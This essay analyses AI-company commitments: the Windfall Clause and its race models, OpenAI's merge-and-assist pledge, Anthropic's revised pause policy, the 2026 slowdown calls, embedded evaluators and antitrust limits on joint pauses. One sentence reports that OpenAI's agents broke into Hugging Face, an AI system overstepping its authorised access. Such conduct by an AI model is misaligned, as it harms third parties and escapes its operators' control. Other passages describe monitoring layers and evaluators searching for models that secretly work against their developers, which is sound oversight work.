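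Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) argue in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that companies have another reason to sign, because sharing the prize could prevent a disaster. They start from Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's 2016 model of an AI race. Each company has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave every company with nothing. If there is no disaster, winning is worth 1 to a company and seeing a rival win is worth less, say 0.5.

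Suppose the leader's capability is 0.2 higher than the runner-up's, and both know it. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below 0.2, which would make winning worth less than 0.2. Coming second is worth half of 0.4, or 0.2, so the runner-up does not try to overtake. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the runner-up would gain by overtaking. The leader therefore chooses 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent.

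Now suppose both companies have promised to give two thirds of the prize to good causes, and each values a dollar given to those causes at 75 cents. The runner-up loses less by coming second, because it values the donations equally whoever makes them. The leader can then be completely safe without being overtaken.

| | No clause | Winner gives away two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster | 60 per cent | 0 |
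| Value to the leader | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Value to the runner-up | 0.20 | 0.67 |

To get everyone to join, Bova and colleagues propose a clause that takes effect only if every competitor signs. No company then has to fear being bound while a rival is not, but a single refusal blocks the clause.

Whether companies gain from signing depends on how much they value the money they donate. In the standard example of Bova and colleagues, two companies do not yet know their capabilities, which can be anywhere from 0 to 2. Both gain by promising to donate the entire prize as long as a donated dollar is worth at least 58 cents to them. With five companies, the average chance of disaster rises from 23 to 45 per cent, and a donated dollar needs to be worth only 33 cents. Bova and colleagues therefore conclude that companies have most reason to sign when the race is most dangerous. But a company that cared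 only about its own profit would value a donated dollar at close to zero, and would have no reason to sign any clause in the model.

### Would the leader stay in?

Bova and colleagues also compare an early clause, which companies sign before they know their capabilities, with a late one. They find that companies are often more willing to join late. Once companies know how close the race is, they can promise just enough to make it safe, such as two thirds in the example, whereas an early clause has to cover every possible race and may require them to promise everything. Bova and colleagues infer that companies that signed early would not want to leave. The leader might want a weaker clause, but it would still prefer the original to having none.

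The paper's formulas support this only when the race is close. Suppose the companies in the standard example promise to donate the entire prize, and a donated dollar is again worth 75 cents to them. Under the clause, each gets 0.75 whoever wins. Without it, each expects 0.58, so both sign. They then learn their capabilities. If the leader is more than 0.375 ahead, it could choose a safety level above 0.75 without the clause and would be better off leaving the agreement. That happens in about two thirds of races. In more than half of all races, the leader is so far ahead that it could be completely safe without a clause, so it would gain nothing from signing one at that point.

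In this model, a company far ahead of its rival would act safely even without the clause, so its departure would not cause a disaster. But O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the clause mainly to share wealth, and the winner's departure would defeat that purpose. The model therefore fits the usual pattern better than Bova and colleagues suggest, since both companies would sign before they knew their positions and the leader would usually regret signing.

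### Directors' duties

Directors must act in their company's interest, and a promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars looks like a breach of that duty. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that courts judge a decision by what the directors could expect when they made it. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, courts give directors wide freedom and ask only whether a gift is reasonable. They use the tax rule that lets companies deduct gifts of up to 10 per cent of their income as a guide.

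O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to stock options. In 2005 Facebook, valued at $100 million earlier that year, granted options to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. When he exercised them in 2012 and 2013, they were worth more than $5.3 billion. That would have been absurd pay for running a small company, but nobody knew in 2005 how large Facebook would become.

This defence works only for early promises. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that signing could breach directors' duties if windfall profits were imminent. If a company waited until it was clearly winning, its directors might therefore be unable to sign lawfully.

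### Breaking the promise

American courts generally enforce a promise to a charity, and O'Keefe and colleagues think they would enforce this one. *England & Wales & Windfalls* finds enforcement much less certain under English law. It finds no problem with directors' duties, but it warns that a charity might have no adequate remedy if the company broke its promise.

Courts usually award damages equal to what the injured party has lost. If a company broke the promise before it earned a windfall, an English court would have to estimate the chance of a windfall, and it could dismiss that chance as speculation. A court that put the chance at 1 per cent might award about $1 billion for a promise that could turn out to be worth trillions. The low odds of a windfall let directors sign the promise, but they would also reduce the damages for breaking it.

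A company that had already won could refuse to pay its $488 billion and wait for the charity to sue. If it had a 90 per cent chance of losing the lawsuit and would then owe only the original sum, refusing would save it an average of $49 billion a year, before legal fees.

A partial remedy is to promise shares instead of cash, because English courts are more willing to order a company to hand over something unique than to keep an ordinary promise to pay money. O'Keefe and colleagues also favor shares because they might solve a problem with investors, who would otherwise prefer a company that had promised nothing. A signatory could raise money by issuing new shares with a prior claim on any windfall.

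A company might also try to avoid the clause without openly breaking it. It could move its profits to a subsidiary, so O'Keefe and colleagues would bind the parent company and count the whole group's profits together. It could pay the profits to shareholders first, but the law requires companies to allow for their debts before paying dividends. If it sold its AI system to a company that had not signed the clause, the sale price would count as profit.

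The last answer works only if the price reflects what the system will earn. If a company sold a promising system for $20 billion before anyone else realised it would be worth trillions, the charity would receive almost nothing. *England & Wales & Windfalls* suggests an explicit duty to act in good faith and a requirement to give a day's notice before any such transfer, so that the charity has time to ask a court to stop it. But English judges have often read good-faith duties narrowly, and a company can hide its intentions.

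O'Keefe and colleagues also admit that a company with windfall profits would be among the most powerful organisations in the world and might bribe or threaten officials. They suggest giving the charity access to any AI that would help the company in court, but the company would have to provide that access when it least wanted to.

### Would governments step in first?

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* argues that governments would probably split up, regulate or nationalise an AI company before it owed much under the clause. In the 1970s the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, had revenue of less than 2 per cent of US output, or about 0.4 per cent of the world's, and it was still broken up. The British Crown took over the East India Company, which had ruled much of India with its own armies.

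Bell's figure is for revenue, and the windfall threshold is for profit, so an AI company would have to become much larger than Bell before it paid the 20 per cent rate. But American law does not forbid a monopoly that a company wins fairly, as O'Keefe and colleagues note, and a government might hesitate to break up a national champion. They also give fear of seizure as one reason for companies to sign the clause. They describe a Belgian mining company that made huge profits from uranium for the atomic bomb and worried about criticism and nationalisation. In 1946 it offered the colonial government of the Congo a cheque for social welfare. The governor refused it because he did not want to draw attention to the company's profits.

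If a government took over the winning company, the clause might pay nothing, and that government would probably spend most of the windfall on its own citizens. The clause's main advantage over a national tax is that it could pay people everywhere.

The Collective Intelligence Project also objects that the clause pays out only after wealth and power are concentrated. It would rather spread computing power, skills and ownership earlier. It says that a company with profits equal to 10 per cent of world output would give away less than 2 per cent of its profits, but that figure is a share of world output, not of profits. The company would owe a substantial 18 per cent of its profits, though its owners would still keep over 8 per cent of world output.

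### Where things stand in late 2026

No leading AI company is publicly known to have signed a Windfall Clause. OpenAI came closest in 2019, when it set up a company controlled by its original non-profit and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in. Anything above the cap would go to the non-profit.

OpenAI dropped the caps when it restructured in October 2025, and investors now hold ordinary shares. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26 per cent, then worth some $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had told employees in May 2025 that the caps made sense when it looked as if one company might dominate, but not in a world with many strong ones.

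The foundation will do better under the new terms if OpenAI is merely very successful, because the foundation owns a share of every dollar from the start. It will probably do worse if OpenAI earns the vast profits that the caps were designed for. The promise lasted six years, and OpenAI replaced it before it had cost any investor money.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued to return it to its former non-profit structure and sought $150 billion in damages. Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026) reports that the jury found he had sued after the statute of limitations expired. The verdict therefore gives little guidance on whether a court would enforce a promise like the caps.

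Some founders have made personal promises. Altman signed the Giving Pledge in 2024, promising to give away at least half his wealth, and Anthropic's founders have said they will give away 80 per cent of theirs. The Giving Pledge is not binding, and personal promises do not cover the shares that outside investors own. A company can make a promise that covers all its owners, as Google did before it went public in 2004. It said it would contribute about 1 per cent of its equity and profits to charitable work, and it followed through the next year.

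O'Keefe and colleagues describe another proposal, in which a public fund buys shares in AI companies and passes the dividends to everyone. The fund would pay out even if no company ever earned a windfall, but somebody would have to pay for the shares now. In 2020 they expected intense opposition to governments acquiring shares in companies. In August 2025 the American government took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel, which makes public ownership seem less unlikely, although the aim was to support a struggling manufacturer.

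Current profits are still far below a windfall. In 2018 Apple earned about 0.06 per cent of gross world product, and only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned more than 0.1 per cent. World output was roughly $117 trillion in 2025, so payments would have started at a profit of $117 billion, or 0.1 per cent of output. Alphabet, Apple and Microsoft each earned more than that before tax in their 2025 financial years, while OpenAI lost money in 2025. A company with a profit of $150 billion would have owed about $330 million, and would have needed to earn nearly eight times as much to reach the 20 per cent rate.

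Signing has probably become more expensive, because large AI profits seem closer than they did in 2019. If a company thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2040, and would then owe $488 billion a year under the clause, its expected cost of signing in 2026 is about $141 billion. For a rival that puts its chance at 1 per cent, the cost is $14 billion.

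## OpenAI's promise to assist a rival and other pledges between AI developers

OpenAI made an early promise that was more demanding than its profit caps. In its 2018 Charter, a public statement of principles, it promised that if a suitable rival was about to build AGI first, it would stop competing and help that rival finish. This is known as its merge-and-assist commitment, although the Charter does not mention a merger.

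### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI feared that developers would race towards AGI with no time for safety precautions. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI before it did. By AGI it meant highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It gave one example of a trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and would settle everything else in an agreement with that project.

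Nobody knows what assisting a rival project would involve. OpenAI might lend it researchers and computers, or do little more than cancel its own next training run.

OpenAI gave up little by making the promise in 2018. It was a non-profit with no product to abandon, and it could not know whether a rival would build AGI first. It also wrote in the Charter that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build safe AGI. An organisation that believed this would lose little by stepping aside. In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still presented the clause as a safeguard, alongside the profit caps.

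Bova and colleagues' race model shows why such a promise is hard to keep. In the example where winning is worth 1 and the leader is 0.2 ahead, the runner-up's threat to overtake limits the leader's safety level to 0.4. If the runner-up steps aside, the leader can be completely safe and the runner-up's position is worth 0.5 instead of 0.2, so both companies gain. But once the leader has slowed down, the runner-up can rejoin the race with a safety level just below 0.8, overtake, and expect a payoff of almost 0.8.

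The runner-up therefore keeps its word only if it values the rival's success at 0.8 or more. A company that cared that much would not have tried to overtake even without a promise, and the leader could have been completely safe, so an unenforceable promise changes nothing in this model.

OpenAI probably also values a rival's success less than it did as a non-profit. The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* reports that SoftBank invested $41 billion in OpenAI after its October 2025 restructuring. Such investors would gain little from helping another company win.

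### Who decides whether to stop

OpenAI would be the judge of every condition in the clause, and it is also the company that would have to stop.

| What has to be true | How OpenAI could conclude that it is not |
|---|---|
| The rival shares the right values | The rival would keep too much power for itself |
| The rival takes safety seriously | OpenAI cannot see how the rival works |
| The rival is close to AGI | Its chance of success within two years is only 45 per cent |
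| The rival is ahead of OpenAI | OpenAI is just as close |
| The two can agree on terms | The talks fail |

Any of these conclusions could be honest. The students in the motorcycle case favoured their own side even though they had all read the same file, and OpenAI would be judging a rival whose files it had never seen. On 18 November 2026 Altman said he did not know whether Anthropic's approach was safe, and that Anthropic did not really know what OpenAI was doing either. He called this a "race dynamic in the fog of war", according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*.

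A close race makes the example trigger especially hard to apply. Suppose a rival has an even chance of finishing within 24 months, and OpenAI has an even chance of finishing within 27. Only the rival meets the test now, but in three months OpenAI will meet it too and could say that nobody is ahead. OpenAI would have those three months to recognise the rival's lead, decide that the rival was safe and negotiate terms.

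The decision would probably fall to OpenAI's boards. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), compiled by critics of OpenAI, counts eleven directors on the foundation's board, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. Most of the people considering whether the mission required OpenAI to stop would therefore also be responsible for the business that would stop. A rival would find it hard to sue because it gave nothing in return for the promise.

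### Whether the clause still applies

In April 2026, OpenAI published a new set of principles that left out the clause, and Euronews (2026) took this to mean that the company would no longer step aside. The clause was still in the Charter on OpenAI's website in June, but in a policy agenda that month, OpenAI (2026) stated that five newer principles guide its work. OpenAI does not seem to have formally withdrawn the clause, but it no longer appears to plan around it.

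In *Their principles*, the critic caput treats the missing clause as part of a wider retreat, counting twelve mentions of AGI in the Charter and two in the new text. Feedbagel's *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors* summarises an argument that OpenAI should now yield to Anthropic, because Anthropic's safety culture makes it the kind of project the Charter describes. But the clause applies only if Anthropic is also close to AGI and ahead of OpenAI, which is much harder to establish.

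OpenAI does not appear to have explained how it would judge whether the trigger had been met, but Altman has given a reason to doubt the idea behind it. In April he compared AGI to a "ring of power" and argued that nobody should have the ring. Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026) reports that in September he warned that one laboratory could end up with too much power. If he is right, it would be dangerous for the second-best developer to use its staff and computers to help the best. This objection is serious, but it applied equally in 2018.

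No other leading developer seems to have promised to assist a rival. Anthropic came closest in June 2026, when it wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It would then stop competing for a while, but it would not have to help anyone.

### A pause that came to depend on being ahead

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause development of its models if it lacked adequate safeguards, regardless of what its rivals did. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, both from that month, report that Anthropic dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

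In an essay that June, Anthropic argued against pausing alone. It said such a pause "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider public deliberation that is missing (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Anthropic also warned that everyone could be less safe if the least cautious developers caught up.

Anthropic's critics think the company abandoned the promise when it began to matter. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the change in a list of reasons to doubt what Anthropic stands for, which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. According to the list, Anthropic also commented that "you can't do safety from second place" after the companies signed a safety accord at the White House in September. Amodei answered by listing costly choices, including delaying a model called Mythos and refusing to sell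 to companies based in China. thezvi accepts that these choices cost Anthropic a good deal.

Anthropic's argument is sound if less careful developers would take its place. But it was just as sound in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise anyway. Since then, Anthropic has gone from trailing OpenAI to competing with it for first place, so it now has more to lose by keeping the promise.

OpenAI's clause applies only if OpenAI is behind, and Anthropic's revised policy calls for a pause only if Anthropic is well ahead. Neither company has to stop if the two are roughly level, which is when a race is most dangerous.

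### Asking for a slowdown with the leaders in view

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary. Fortune (2026) reports that the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao.

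*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, went further and called for slower progress. Amodei proposed that each company let independent evaluators work inside it with access similar to that of employees, and Anthropic immediately committed to this. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and democratic governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian ones.

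Altman agreed the same day that companies should pace development and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied "Dario is right", and that neither man had endorsed the whole plan.

Meta did not join them. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He may think companies can manage the safety of their own models. Meta was also behind Anthropic and OpenAI, so a joint slowdown would have been less attractive to it.

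On 29 September Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the heads of Google and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor and have a committee of independent directors oversee it all. The companies also agreed to meet regularly about standards.

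The accord is voluntary and sets no limit on the speed of development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Zuckerberg welcomed it, which didn't require him to give up anything he had defended two weeks earlier. None of the controls would reduce a company's lead by much, so the companies could agree to them without settling who was ahead.

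### What the promises had produced by December

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations, whose terms the blogger thezvi describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models could secretly work against their developers. METR will examine one large training run. Transluce has six weeks to review some of OpenAI's tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

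The assessors have much less than the "employee-like access" Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a researcher who complained that they cannot read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any serious conversation with an employee the company has not approved. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

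OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI cannot remove a finding just for being unfavourable, and Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something an employee said. But none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which thezvi considers the main job of an embedded evaluator.

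Anthropic says it has also begun working with embedded evaluators. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic will pay one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. A contract of that size gives Accenture a reason to keep Anthropic happy.

The companies have not agreed on a common limit to the pace of development, but two have slowed down separately. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for a time in September, and says this had a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)). On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of building it, from November to January at the earliest. It will also wait 14 days before using any model that advances the frontier to help make later models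 more capable. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that it will delay further if its security and alignment work is not good enough by January.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one, and that the company alone decides when it is ready. Anthropic probably did move the date, because it had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share sale prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But nobody can check whether the delay slowed the company down, since a company can use the time to prepare a better training run.

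Other companies continued to release models. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's plans. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, had supported Amodei's proposal in September.

### Whether the leaders know who will win

The leading companies know their current positions fairly well. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was already winning when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. It had just had two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to go public. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are so far ahead that others will struggle to catch up.

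But Amodei wrote in November that the top American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. With gaps that small, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can each still hope to win and fear losing, so they are partly behind a veil of ignorance. Smaller companies know that they are unlikely to come first, so they are much less uncertain about the outcome.

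A short lead also limits what a company can do alone without falling behind. For example, a company that is 13 weeks ahead might lose a week of its lead for every week it waits.

| Who waits, and for how long | Lead afterwards |
|---|---|
| The leader alone, 14 days | 11 weeks |
| The leader alone, six weeks | 7 weeks |
| The leader alone, 90 days | None |
| Everybody, 90 days | 13 weeks |

A wait that applies to every developer preserves the leader's advantage, which may explain why Anthropic imposed a 14-day wait on itself while asking Congress to require 60 to 90 days of all frontier developers. In September Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". The leader can therefore want a slowdown even when it knows it is ahead, and its rivals may distrust a slowdown because it would preserve that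 lead.

The leader would give up much more under a pact to share the winnings, and none of the 2026 proposals includes one. The companies' proposals also concern risks that would hurt all of them, such as losing control of their models. This gives them a reason to cooperate whoever is ahead, as in the climate example where every country shared the same damage.

OpenAI has said that it wants a competitive ecosystem, not a race with a single winner. But IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes Trump as saying at the signing that there would be a winner and a loser and "you're probably not going to have a second place". If companies believe him, they have a strong reason to defend even a lead of a few weeks.

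### When a pause looks like a cartel

Rival companies that agree to slow down may also be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn some kinds "per se", without hearing a justification, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output. Felstead explains that a joint pause is in form an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

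A court might agree to weigh the benefits of a pause, but a safety defense has failed before. An association of engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that argument as "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which, if a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses and other developers pause work on similar models. Felstead thinks the legal risk depends on how firmly the companies bind themselves.

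| How the pause works | Risk under competition law | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Low, because they have agreed on nothing | Rivals may carry on |
| Each signs a contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Moderate | One company's failed test still restrains another |
| The companies sign with one another | High, and perhaps illegal per se | Lawyers may advise against signing |
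| A statute requires it | Little | Congress has to pass it |

Commitments, notices, inspections and penalties would make a pause more likely to hold, but they would also be good evidence of an illegal agreement. A company that loses an antitrust suit can face triple damages, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government approves of the pause. OpenAI's 2018 clause has the same legal problem, because carrying it out would mean agreeing with a competitor to stop competing.

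The government has not made the law much clearer. The Biden administration withdrew the guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. Its successor began work on new ones in February 2026 but had issued none by July, according to aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel*. One submission suggested leniency for joint research by companies with less than 25 per cent of a market. Small developers in 2018 would have met that test more easily than today's leaders.

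In September Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, responded that when companies want both regulation and an antitrust exemption, "all of my alarm bells go off". He thought they were asking for barriers against new competitors (The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). OpenAI's chief lobbyist said that his company, Anthropic and Google had already been working together on safety for weeks and needed no waiver to talk about it.

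Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains why both sides may be partly right. A 2014 policy lets companies share technical information about cyber threats, and similar exchanges about dangerous AI behaviour would probably be lawful. The policy does not cover agreements about how fast to develop models or when to release them. Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, has offered to meet any laboratory with a specific concern.

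Legislation would remove most of the difficulty with competition law, because companies do not break that law by obeying a statute. By 30 November, Amodei (2026) was asking in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for a law that would require risk assessments, outside audits, embedded evaluators and the 60-to-90-day wait. A public agency could extend the wait and block training that did not meet safety standards. This would also deal with reneging, since a company would no longer decide for itself whether it had to stop.

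Congress would be writing such a law when everyone can see which companies lead. Aidan Gomez, who co-founded a smaller developer, Cohere, had already objected in September to letting "a small group of commercially aligned companies" write the rules. Amodei's law would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so it would exempt most small developers, but any that caught up would have to bear the costs of complying.
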